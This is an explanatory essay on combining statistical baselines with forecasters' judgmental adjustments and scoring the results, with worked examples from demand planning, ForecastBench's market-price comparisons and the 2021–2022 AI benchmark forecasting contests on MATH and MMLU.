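The simplest rule gives the model and the forecaster equal weight. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compared statistical models with managers in five business forecasting situations. In all five, a combination of the two did better than either alone. The combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single forecast. This was a gain of 16%, which implies a rise from about 0.56 to 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch then assessed a rule of thumb, "50% model + 50% manager", as a substitute for working out the best weights.

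Averaging two forecasts works when they miss on opposite sides of the outcome. Suppose a trend gives 60% for a benchmark, an expert who hasn't seen the trend says 72%, and the outcome is 67%. The forecasts miss by 7 and 5 points, but their average, 66%, misses by only 1. If the outcome is 75%, both forecasts are too low, and the average misses by 9 points, midway between their errors of 15 and 3. The average therefore never misses by more than the midpoint of the two errors.

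How much it gains depends on how closely the errors are related. If both forecasts are unbiased with a typical error of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average has a typical error of

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

The equal average's typical error is 29% smaller than σ when the errors are independent, 13% smaller when ρ is 0.5 and only 5% smaller when ρ is 0.8. With a higher correlation, the person must also be more accurate for the equal average to beat the model alone. The person's typical error must be less than 1.7 times the model's when the errors are independent, 1.3 times when ρ is 0.5 and 1.1 times when ρ is 0.8.

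Armstrong (2001) writes in *Combining Forecasts* that forecast errors are almost always positively correlated, and he recommends combining methods that differ and draw on different data. He cites a study by Lobo and Nair of quarterly earnings forecasts for 96 firms. Compared with the average error of the two component forecasts, combining two judgmental forecasts reduced error by 0.6%, combining two extrapolations by 2.1%, and combining one of each by 5.2%.

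Across 30 comparisons, Armstrong found that equal weighting reduced errors by an average of 12.5%. But this reduction is also relative to the typical forecast in the combination, which an average will almost always at least match. Someone who already has a baseline needs to know whether averaging beats that baseline. It did in Weinberg's study of attendance at 15 performing-arts events, which Armstrong describes. The average error was 31.2% for the model, 34.8% for the managers, and 28.9% for the average of the two forecasts.

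An adjusted forecast is poorly suited to being averaged with the baseline, because the forecaster started from that baseline. If they raise a baseline of 60% to 70%, averaging the two gives 65%, which halves the adjustment. Fildes and colleagues point out that this helps people who adjust too far and hurts people who stay too close to the baseline. To get a real second opinion, a benchmark forecaster should write down a figure before fitting the trend, or use a forecast by someone who worked from other information. Even then, the errors in the two forecasts will be related, since anyone who follows AI has seen charts of past scores.

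### Estimating a weight from past adjustments

A forecaster with a record of past adjustments can estimate how much of each one to keep. With B, F and A again standing for baseline, final forecast and outcome, the regression is

A − B = w × (F − B) + error.

The least-squares estimate of the weight is

w = Σ(F − B)(A − B) / Σ(F − B)²,

and the corrected forecast is B + w × (F − B). A weight of 0 means that past adjustments contained no useful information, so the forecaster should keep the baseline. At 0.5 they should make half the adjustment they had in mind, and at 1 they should make all of it. A weight above 1 means that past adjustments were too timid. At 1.5, for example, a planned increase of 10 points should become 15.

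The best weight on an adjustment can be below 1 even if the forecaster has no bias toward high or low figures. If each adjustment is the change that was needed plus unrelated noise, and the two have equal variance, then half of the variance in the adjustments is noise and the best weight is 0.5. People tend not to allow for this noise. Cox and Summers, in *Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales*, found that experienced retail buyers made projections that were too extreme, and that a model based on statistical regression outperformed them.

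Benchmark forecasters have too few cases to estimate the weight precisely. Suppose a forecaster made four adjustments, of +10, +5, −4 and +8 points, and the outcomes differed from the baseline by +6, −1, −3 and +3. The estimated weight is 91 / 205, or 0.44. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.93, which is consistent with ignoring the forecaster's adjustments and with accepting them almost in full. Without the first case, the estimate falls to 0.30, because squaring gives the largest adjustments the most influence.

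Armstrong recommends equal weights by default, but unequal weights can be more accurate when strong evidence supports them. In Lobo's later study of company earnings, weights based on past accuracy reduced the average error from 56% to 52.8%. Armstrong suggests moving estimated weights toward equal ones, perhaps halfway, though he says there is little evidence on how best to set the weights. He also recommends applying the rule mechanically. In one experiment he cites, 35 people combined pairs of forecasts by judgment, which took longer and was less accurate than combining them mechanically.

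*Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, describes a related correction by the economist Henri Theil. It regresses outcomes directly on past forecasts:

outcome = a₀ + a₁ × forecast + error.

The intercept, a₀, corrects a habit of forecasting too high or too low by a constant amount. But the equation leaves out the baseline, so it can't show whether departing from the baseline helped. The chapter reports some evidence that the correction works, but cautions that forecasters' biases may change as they gain experience. Forecasters who know their figures will be corrected may also try to offset the correction.

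### How the corrections worked on planners' forecasts

Fildes and colleagues tried both rules on the demand planners' adjustments at the three manufacturers and the retailer. They estimated separate weights for increases and cuts from roughly the first 80% of each company's data, then tested them on the rest. Their regression also estimated a weight for the baseline instead of fixing that weight at 1. The table shows percentage errors in the test data.

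| Planners' change | Error | Baseline | Planners' forecast | Half the change | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | Mean | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| | Median | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | Mean | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| | Median | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| Retailer, upward | Mean | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
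| | Median | 26.1% | 41.8% | 31.1% | 21.1% |
| Retailer, downward | Mean | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| | Median | 28.0% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 11.8% |

Both rules improved the planners' increases, which had been too large. Halving the increases still left the retailer's forecasts worse than the baseline. At the manufacturers, even the estimated weights only reduced the mean error to about the baseline's, although the median error was lower.

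Halving did not work for the planners' cuts. Many of these cuts corrected absurdly high baselines, so halving them restored half of the error. The reported mean error of 49.3% at the manufacturers overstates the harm, though, because it could not exceed 41.2%, the midpoint between the baseline's error and the planners', if every method were scored on the same forecasts. The discrepancy may come from removing different extreme cases for different methods. Halving lowered the median error, but Fildes and colleagues attribute this to one of the three companies, and halving ranked well below the planners' full cuts in their company-by-company comparison.

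The estimated weights hardly changed the manufacturers' downward adjustments, because the best weight on those was close to 1. They helped much more at the retailer, but largely by lowering baselines that the planners had wanted to raise, rather than by making good use of their judgment. For increases, the weights estimated on all the retailer's data were 0.86 on the baseline and 0.27 on the adjustment, so a typical increase of 32.6% became a forecast about 5% below the original baseline.

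Few studies have tested estimated weights of this kind on time series. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the best weights change too much over time to be estimated from past data. They also warn that automatic correction may discourage forecasters, who might then put less effort into their original judgments.

### Probability times effect

When the reason for an adjustment is an event that may not happen, the forecaster can estimate the event's probability and effect separately and multiply them. Suppose the baseline forecast for a hypothetical benchmark is 60%, and a developer may release a system with a new search tool before the forecast date. The forecaster gives the release a probability of 0.6 and expects that it would add 15 points. The adjustment is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points, which raises the forecast to 69%.

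This calculation assumes that 60% is the forecast without the event. If the trend already reflects similar releases, and such a release normally has a probability of 0.4, the adjustment is (0.6 − 0.4) × 15, or 3 points.

Splitting the estimate shows where two people disagree, since they may agree about the effect but not the date. It also lets the forecaster take the effect from past cases, which people don't do reliably by intuition. In the promotion experiment by Fildes and colleagues, 112 business students knew that promotions raised sales by an average of 50%, and their own estimates beforehand also averaged about 50%. Yet they raised the sales forecasts by only 31% on average. The size of the product's previous promotion also influenced them, although it was irrelevant to the next one.

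These students adjusted too little, while planners at the four companies raised forecasts too much. A weight estimated in one setting may therefore be wrong in another, which is a reason not to apply the planners' 0.45 or 0.27 to AI benchmarks.

In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) tested a method in which the forecaster only indicates that a special event will occur and an algorithm estimates its effect. This was more accurate than letting people adjust the model's forecast, correcting their adjustments statistically, or combining their forecasts with the model's. Benchmark forecasters rarely have enough similar events to train an algorithm, but they can list past releases of the same kind and use the average gain.

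Suppose the forecaster now averages the 69% with the baseline to be careful, which gives 64.5%. The adjustment has fallen from 15 points to 9 and then to 4.5. An adjustment of 4.5 points would be correct if the release had a probability of 0.3 or would add only 7.5 points, but the forecaster believes neither. They have probably reduced the forecast twice for the same doubt about whether the release will happen.

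An example shows when a second reduction makes sense. Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten past events a probability of 0.6 and an effect of 15 points if it happened. Six happened and added exactly 15 points each, and the other four added nothing. If the forecaster had raised the baseline by the full 15 points each time, the regression would give the adjustments a weight of 0.6. If they had raised it by 9 points, the weight would be 1, because the adjustments already allowed for events that didn't happen. If only three of the ten had happened, the weight on the 9-point adjustments would be 0.5, and halving them would be right because the record would show that the forecaster overestimates such probabilities.

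With no record to go on, a benchmark forecaster should usually multiply the probability by the effect and make no further adjustment. The estimate of the effect should already reflect any doubts about it. If an independent forecast is also available, averaging it with the 69% is reasonable because it adds information, which averaging with the baseline again would not do.

### Points or logits

The size of an adjustment also depends on the scale. Adding 0.5 logits raises a score of 60% to about 71%, but a score of 90% only to about 94%. Both adjustments multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.65, but a system at 90% has far fewer wrong answers left to correct.

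The choice between percentage points and logits matters when the forecaster takes an effect from earlier cases. Suppose a new tool once raised a score from 60% to 75%. That doubled the odds from 1.5 to 3, a gain of 0.69 logits. For a benchmark whose baseline is now 90%, adding 15 points gives an impossible 105%, while doubling the odds gives 94.7%. Logits are the better default when the current baseline is far from the earlier one. Points are adequate when the two baselines are close and neither is near the floor or ceiling.

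Choosing between percentage points and logits makes little difference for the invented benchmark. Adding 0.6 × 0.69 logits to 60% gives 69.4%, compared with 69% in points. The choice matters more when averaging forecasts that are far apart. The midpoint of 60% and 90% is 75% in points and 78.6% in logits, so the forecaster should choose the scale before seeing which answer they prefer.

### Changing the interval instead of the median

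The score should be near 75% if the release happens and near 60% if it doesn't, so the forecaster doesn't particularly expect a score of 69%, even though that is the forecast. With a typical error of 5 points around each figure, the 80% interval runs from about 57% to 80%, compared with 54% to 66% for the baseline. Reporting 69% with the baseline's interval width would hide most of the uncertainty created by the possible release.

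For less likely events, the interval should change much more than the median. If the release had a probability of 0.2, the median would rise from 60% to only 61.6%. The bottom of the 80% interval would stay near 54%, but the top would rise from 66% to 75%. The forecaster can leave the median at about 60% and extend the interval upward, but they should be able to name the event that justifies the skew. Professional forecasters' general feelings about skew mostly made forecasts worse in the UK data that Galvão and colleagues studied.

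Uncertainty that doesn't favor a higher or lower score, such as that from thin data, calls for a wider interval on both sides. For example, a forecaster might learn that a benchmark's maintainers will replace a third of the questions, without knowing whether the new ones will be easier or harder. According to *Human judgment*, people's intervals tend to be too narrow because people ignore or discount extreme cases, and making them assign probabilities to extreme outcomes has given promising results. Before settling on an interval, the forecaster could write down the probability of a score below 45% and the probability of one above 85%.

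Disagreement between two fitting windows is often a reason to widen the interval. Suppose a long window gives 55% and a short one gives 75%, each with a typical error of 5 points, and there is no good reason to prefer either. Their average is 65%. If the forecaster keeps the typical error at 5 points, the 80% interval is 59% to 71%, which excludes both windows' central forecasts.

A mixture avoids this. The forecaster gives each baseline a weight and averages the probabilities instead of the scores. With weights q and 1 − q, the probability that the outcome is at or below any score x is

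P(x) = q × P₁(x) + (1 − q) × P₂(x),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities from the two baselines. In practice, a computer can pick a baseline at random according to the weights, draw an outcome from it and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 80% of the draws is the interval.

For the two windows with equal weights, the median is still 65%, but the 80% interval runs from 51% to 79%. The narrower interval of 59% to 71% contains only about 24% of the mixture's probability. The variance of the mixture shows where the extra width comes from:

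q × σ₁² + (1 − q) × σ₂² + q × (1 − q) × (m₁ − m₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the central forecasts and σ₁ and σ₂ their typical errors. The last term measures the disagreement and raises the typical error here from 5 points to 11.2. If the windows had given 58% and 62%, it would have risen only to 5.4. The three windows for METR's time horizon, which gave 22, 45 and 124 hours, can be mixed in the same way with a third of the weight each.

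Mixing gives the same probabilities whether the forecaster works in points or logits. But the median can be very sensitive to the weights when the baselines are far apart. Raising the short window's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the median from 65% to 72%, because there is little probability between the two central forecasts. Someone who has a reason to favor one window can change the weights, but a vague preference doesn't justify a 7-point jump. In that case the forecaster should keep equal weights and report the wide interval.

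## Testing whether adjustments improved the forecasts

A forecaster who saved the unadjusted forecasts can check whether the adjustments helped once the outcomes are known. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, says a company needs the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product and week. The no-change forecast can be reconstructed later from the actual sales. SAS's *Judgmental adjustments to the forecast* recommends also saving the forecast after each intermediate step, such as one planner's change and then a committee's. A benchmark forecaster should also record the reason for each adjustment, the time of each forecast, the version of the test and the source of the outcome.

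The time of each forecast matters because a final forecast made in October may beat a September baseline only because a new record score came out in between. A refitted baseline would have included that score too. The forecaster should therefore rerun the baseline's rule on the day of the final forecast and save the result. They should also keep the forecasts they chose not to adjust, so they can check whether that choice was right.

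### Forecast value added in three cases

Gilliland computes forecast value added separately for each step in the forecasting process. For an adjustment, with B, F and A as before and absolute error as the measure of accuracy,

forecast value added = |B − A| − |F − A|.

A positive figure means that the adjustment helped. The table gives three invented benchmark forecasts, with errors in percentage points.

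| Adjustment | No change | Baseline | Final | Outcome | Baseline error | Final error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 52% | 60% | 69% | 72% | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| Harmed | 61% | 70% | 78% | 71% | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| Neutral | 45% | 50% | 56% | 53% | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the second case the baseline was too low, so a forecaster who counted only correct directions would record a success. On average, the no-change forecast missed by 12.7 points, the baseline by 5.3 and the final forecast by 4.3. Fitting a trend therefore reduced the average error by 7.3 points, and judgment reduced it by one more. Gilliland reports the opposite result for judgment at the manufacturer Newell Rubbermaid, where the statistical forecast was 5 points more accurate than the no-change forecast and overrides then reduced accuracy by 2 points.

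A dozen adjustments are too few to separate skill from luck. If eight of 12 improve the forecast, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 90%. It would take about 200 independent adjustments to distinguish a 57% success rate from the 50% expected by chance.

### Why the error measure can reverse the verdict

Percentage errors divide the miss by the outcome, so they become very large when the outcome is small. Suppose a forecaster raises one benchmark's forecast from 60% to 75%, and the score turns out to be 80%. They raise another from 3% to 6%, and that score turns out to be 2%. The adjustments reduce the average miss from 10.5 points to 4.5, but they increase the average percentage error from 38% to 103%, because missing a score of 2% by 4 points counts as a 200% error.

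In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) found that this problem had distorted the evidence on demand planners. Dividing by actual sales exaggerates the damage from upward changes, which is greatest when sales turn out low, and understates the damage from downward changes, which is greatest when sales turn out high. Percentage errors also favor low forecasts. If sales are equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50 units, a forecast of 30 minimizes the average miss in units, but a forecast of 22 has a lower average percentage error.

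Their alternative compares the planners with the baseline separately for each product and then averages the ratios. For product i, with nᵢ outcomes, let

rᵢ = (mean absolute error of final forecasts) / (mean absolute error of baselines).

The average relative error is

exp(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ).

A value of 0.90 means that adjustments typically cut the error by 10%. Averaging the logarithms treats improvement and deterioration evenly. If planners halve the error for one product and double it for another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and the formula gives 1. The ordinary average of the ratios is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the planners did harm.

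Davydenko and Fildes applied it to an extended data set from the household products company, one of the manufacturers in the 2009 study.

| | Upward | Downward | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustments | 3,394 | 1,385 | 4,779 |
| Mean percentage error (trimmed), baseline | 31.0% | 48.7% | 34.5% |
| Mean percentage error (trimmed), final | 40.6% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Median percentage error, baseline | 25.5% | 23.9% | 25.0% |
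| Median percentage error, final | 20.7% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Average relative error | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Adjustments that improved the forecast | 53.5% | 66.1% | 57.1% |

The adjustments made the forecasts less accurate overall when scored by mean percentage error, but more accurate when scored by average relative error. By relative error, cuts still did much better than increases, but the increases helped slightly instead of doing harm. This result comes from one company, and the same measure probably wouldn't show that the retailer's increases helped, because they doubled even the median error.

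The formula needs several outcomes per series, which benchmark forecasters rarely have. With only one outcome per series, it reduces to a measure that Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recommended for tuning a model across many series. Davydenko and Fildes show that this measure can overrate a method that is usually close but sometimes far off. It can also give too much weight to a case where the baseline was close by luck. In the three invented cases, the ratios are 0.25, 7 and 1, which gives an average relative error of 1.21. By this measure, the adjustments made the forecasts 21% worse, although they reduced the average miss by 19%. The reversal is entirely due to the second case, where the baseline happened to miss by only one point.

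### Scores for benchmarks, time horizons and probabilities

For benchmark scores, averaging the absolute errors is simpler, either in percentage points or in logits. The two units can give opposite answers about whether adjustments helped. Suppose one adjustment moves a forecast from 50% to 60% and the outcome is 50%, while another moves a forecast from 90% to 97% and the outcome is 97%. The first adds 10 points of error and the second removes 7, so the adjustments did harm on average. In logits, the first adds 0.41 and the second removes 1.28, so they helped. Points suit someone who wants to know the score itself, and logits suit someone who wants to know how fast systems are improving. Before the outcomes arrive, the forecaster should choose the unit and, for logits, set a cap on scores, because a perfect score has an infinite logit.

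Errors in time horizon forecasts should be measured on a logarithmic scale, because a forecast can be too high by any amount but too low by at most the actual horizon. The error in doublings is |log₂(F / A)|, where F is the forecast and A is the actual horizon. If the actual horizon is 12 hours, a forecast of 3 hours misses by 9 hours and a forecast of 24 hours misses by 12, but the 3-hour forecast is off by two doublings and the 24-hour forecast by only one.

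For a yes-or-no question, such as whether any system will exceed 80% by December, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 improves the score from 0.16 to 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it from 0.36 to 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe.

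Converting the Brier score to another scale can remove the incentive to report one's true belief. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)), so always answering 50% earns 50. For a single question, it depends only on |p − o|, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance then expects an error of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest if they answer 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which uses the index on its leaderboard, acknowledged this after a reader pointed it out, and said that its ranking is unaffected. It is safer to compute value added from Brier scores and convert the averages afterwards, if at all.

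A forecaster who gives a whole distribution can use the continuous ranked probability score,

∫ (P(x) − 1[x ≥ A])² dx,

where P(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, and the bracket is 1 when x is at least A and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For a single figure with no spread it equals the absolute error, and lower is better.

The score can therefore test adjustments that changed only the interval. For the two fitting windows that gave 55% and 75%, a narrow forecast around 65% and an equal mixture of the windows have the same median, so their absolute errors are equal. If the outcome is 75%, the narrow forecast scores 7.3 and the mixture 5.6, where lower is better. If the outcome is 65%, they score 1.2 and 3.7. The average score over many forecasts shows whether widening the intervals improved them.

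### Traps in scoring AI contests

The forecaster has to save the baseline, or at least the exact rule and data that produce it, before the outcome is known, because a baseline chosen afterward can make the same adjustment look helpful or harmful. The three fitting windows for METR's time horizon gave baselines of 22, 45 and 124 hours for the end of 2026. If a forecaster predicts 80 hours and the outcome is 50, the forecast is closer than the 22-hour and 124-hour baselines by more than half a doubling, but further off than the 45-hour baseline by about as much.

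Several benchmarks can also amount to little more than one test. A forecasting survey for 2025 asked about five, and a single strong model can raise the scores on all of them. If errors on n benchmarks have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. A forecaster who raised all five baselines and was right each time may have made one good guess about the year. Testing over several years helps more than adding benchmarks.

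Contest organizers may also add questions because progress looked fast, for example just after a benchmark's best score jumps from 10% to 40%. If the jump was a one-off, a trend fitted through it will be too steep, and anyone who habitually lowers forecasts will look skilled. A trend fitted only to earlier data will be too low, which favors anyone who habitually raises them. Late additions therefore need a separate score. Questions with distant deadlines also need one, because short-range questions resolve first. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raised this objection to FRI's contest in April 2026, when only a fraction of the questions had resolved.

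Finally, the best published score depends on who publishes results. A forecaster may raise a baseline from 70% to 78% after correctly judging that a new system is much better. If its developer never runs the test and the best published score stays at 62%, the adjustment adds 8 percentage points of error. That is a fair way to score a forecast of published results, but a poor test of what the forecaster knew about AI. The forecast record should therefore state which leading systems had published scores by the deadline.

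### When the baseline is a market price

FRI's contest, ForecastBench, is a continually updated test of how well AI systems predict events (Karger, Chen and Halawi, 2024). It offers far more data than any benchmark forecaster has. Each round now has 500 questions, half of them from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. For those questions, entrants in the main contest can see the platform's own probability, which is usually about ten days old. That probability is a baseline, although it comes from a crowd rather than a fixed rule, and an entrant's departure from it is an adjustment.

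*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that several language models copied the market price with little or no adjustment. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It still led all the language models on market questions because the prices were accurate, but a copied price has a forecast value added of zero.

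In *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis from August, Dominus (2026) tested whether entrants' forecasts improved on the market price. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus subtracted the price's Brier score from the entrant's on each question and averaged the differences. Dominus estimated the margin of error by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times, then corrected for running 527 tests. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

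The calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompts, so Dominus is wrong to say that entrants "were handed" it. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant could therefore have improved slightly on the price it saw and still scored worse than the newer one. It is also unclear whether all 527 entrants saw a price, since ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without one, and outside teams don't publish their prompts.

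Dominus's comparison with the older price is fairer, and it still favors the market. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than that price would have if submitted unchanged. This count does not account for chance. Many entries are variants of the same few models, so neither 204 nor 442 is a count of independent failures.

Another part of the analysis avoids the uncertainty about prompts. ForecastBench's own models answered the same questions twice, once with the price and once without. Their typical Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models used the price, but their adjustments made the forecasts worse than the price alone.

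The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reached a more favorable conclusion about AI in July 2026 because it made a different comparison. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions for the first time. FRI cautioned that the intervals overlapped substantially and that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing new systems with old predictions from people who worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but FRI agrees that the predictions are old and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

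Equal accuracy between two forecasters doesn't show whether either beats the market. By Dominus's figures, Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the fresher market price's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better. Each difference is significant if tested alone, but not after the correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. This argument is weak for Cassi, because FRI singled it out for scoring so well on much the same questions. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, but their result depends on only 57 questions.

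In a smaller independent test, Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared systems with the crowd's price on up to 200 market questions and also found no clear winner. Murphy's own system scored 2.3 index points higher than the price, but chance could explain the difference. Differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in performance, so it is essential to compare forecasters on the same questions.

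A prediction market's price is harder to improve on than a trend line, because traders have already used news and judgment to set it. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little error to remove. If the price used for comparison is old, an entrant can beat it without any forecasting skill by looking up the current one, so a fair test compares forecasts made at the same time.

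When a language model adjusts the forecasts, researchers can ask it for a forecast without the baseline, then ask again in a new session with the baseline included. They can't run this experiment on a person, who can't forget the baseline after seeing it. But developers can enter many versions of a model, so the version that scores best will look skilled partly by luck.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market price may still have information that the price lacks. One can test this by predicting outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together. Vaticinus Research (2026) did this over 25 ForecastBench rounds in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Adding a typical model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. In the one round with human data, adding a superforecaster's forecast raised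 it by about 9%. Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, and its paper is a preprint.

Other researchers have found models more useful when they limit how far a model can move the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on which words executives will use in calls with investors. A cautious mixture of the price and a model's revision of it consistently beat the price alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the price beat its model on heavily traded markets, but a combination that gave the model about a third of the weight beat both.

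In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), models lost most of the bets they made when they disagreed strongly with the market price, but the few they won could pay enough to make the betting profitable overall. Counting only how many adjustments succeeded would therefore make such betting look like a failure even when it made money. Models did best when the relevant facts were public but scattered, or when related prices contradicted one another.

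## Benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, compared with past trends

The first large contests to forecast AI benchmark scores had deadlines between 2020 and 2025, so most of their outcomes are known. By 2025 the best systems scored above 97% on a 500-problem version of MATH, and researchers had switched from MMLU to harder successors.

As far as the organizers' accounts show, forecasters in these contests saw the latest score and sometimes a few earlier ones, but no fitted trend. The contests therefore did not directly test judgmental adjustment, and one has to calculate afterwards what a trend would have predicted to find out whether the forecasters departed from it.

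### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions. Something Something v2 tests video recognition. The fourth benchmark measures how well systems classify CIFAR-10 images altered to fool them. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

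| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any system would pass 20% on MATH. Robustness to altered images was the only measure that fell short of the median forecast.

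Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval forecasters could enter, which explains some of the failure but probably not the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MMLU result might have fallen inside his interval if he had been free to choose any distribution. He was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. The MATH score reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

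A participant later recalled that Hypermind's page plotted the current score, and he suspected that this led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores. For MATH, the best score was 6.9%, from the paper that introduced the benchmark. A slope can't be fitted to a single record, so the available baselines were a forecast of no change and a slope taken from another test.

A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, for the second option. The best score on LAMBADA had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, and the same gain in logits would have taken MATH from 6.9% to about 48%. But the reader proposed LAMBADA after seeing the outcome, and someone choosing in 2021 could just as well have picked a benchmark on which scores had barely risen.

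The forecasters predicted steady growth. Their median forecasts for MATH over the four years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, which Steinhardt described as accelerating progress. Converted to odds, each forecast is 1.7 to 2.4 times the one before, so the path is roughly a straight line in logits. Steinhardt found the predicted growth surprisingly fast at the time, but the actual odds grew almost 14-fold by the first deadline.

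The researchers who built MATH had looked at a different trend. According to Planned Obsolescence, they found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and wrote that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. They were largely right about what would cause progress. The record of 50.3% came from Minerva, a very large Google language model with extra training on technical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and its developers took the most common answer from many attempts. This last step alone added almost 17 points. Forecasters could not tell from the trend with model size when somebody would combine these methods.

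Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The best score the day before was still about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high and a forecast of no change almost exactly right. The jump is an extreme case of the variation in record sizes that Erdil and Sevilla measured. The forecasters' intervals were still far too narrow, but the 38-point miss is weak evidence about whether they expected the wrong rate of progress.

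MMLU had only a few earlier scores. In the data Steinhardt later used, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in July 2020 and UnifiedQA scored 48.9% that October. A straight line through these two points on a logit scale reaches 83% in June 2022. A similar line from GPT-2, which was released in February 2019 and scored 32.4%, to UnifiedQA reaches 66%, close to the actual 67.5%. Neither line is reliable, because there are so few scores and the three systems were trained in different ways. Both projections are above the median forecast of 57.1%, which suggests that the forecasters expected slower progress than the available scores implied.

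### Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt thought that most machine-learning researchers, including himself, would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. To test himself, in July 2022 he published forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasoning. He developed them in a one-hour exercise with his research group.

For MATH, he began with the past rate of progress. The best score had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which he put at 2.9 points a month. (The dates are almost 16 months apart, so 2.7 is closer.) Another year at his rate would give 85.1%. He then looked at other benchmarks, where progress had often slowed after a huge early gain, and guessed that MATH scores would rise 60% as fast as before, which gave 71%.

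He also estimated the next year's progress from its possible sources:

- a better way to choose among a model's many answers: easily 8 points, perhaps 25
- training on more mathematical text: about 5 points
- a better-trained version of the underlying model: about 4 points, if anyone built it
- better prompting to reason step by step: 3 to 5 points, perhaps 10
- a larger model: a couple of points

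He expected a gain of 21 points if a large organization tried to improve the score, with a one-in-four chance of less than 14 and a one-in-five chance of more than 28. The median forecast was again 71%. As a further check, his group estimated that arithmetic mistakes caused about 30% of Minerva's remaining errors, so fixing them would add 15 points.

Steinhardt also considered that nobody might try to improve the MATH score. He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for major work on mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. He estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress from either source, double the product of the two probabilities, because gaps in the two fields probably coincide and developers of new models might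 not test them on MATH.

Steinhardt combined these estimates by intuition, leaning upward because he had underestimated progress before. His first distribution had a median of 71%. After seeing that the crowd's median on the prediction platform Metaculus was 74%, he raised his own to 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

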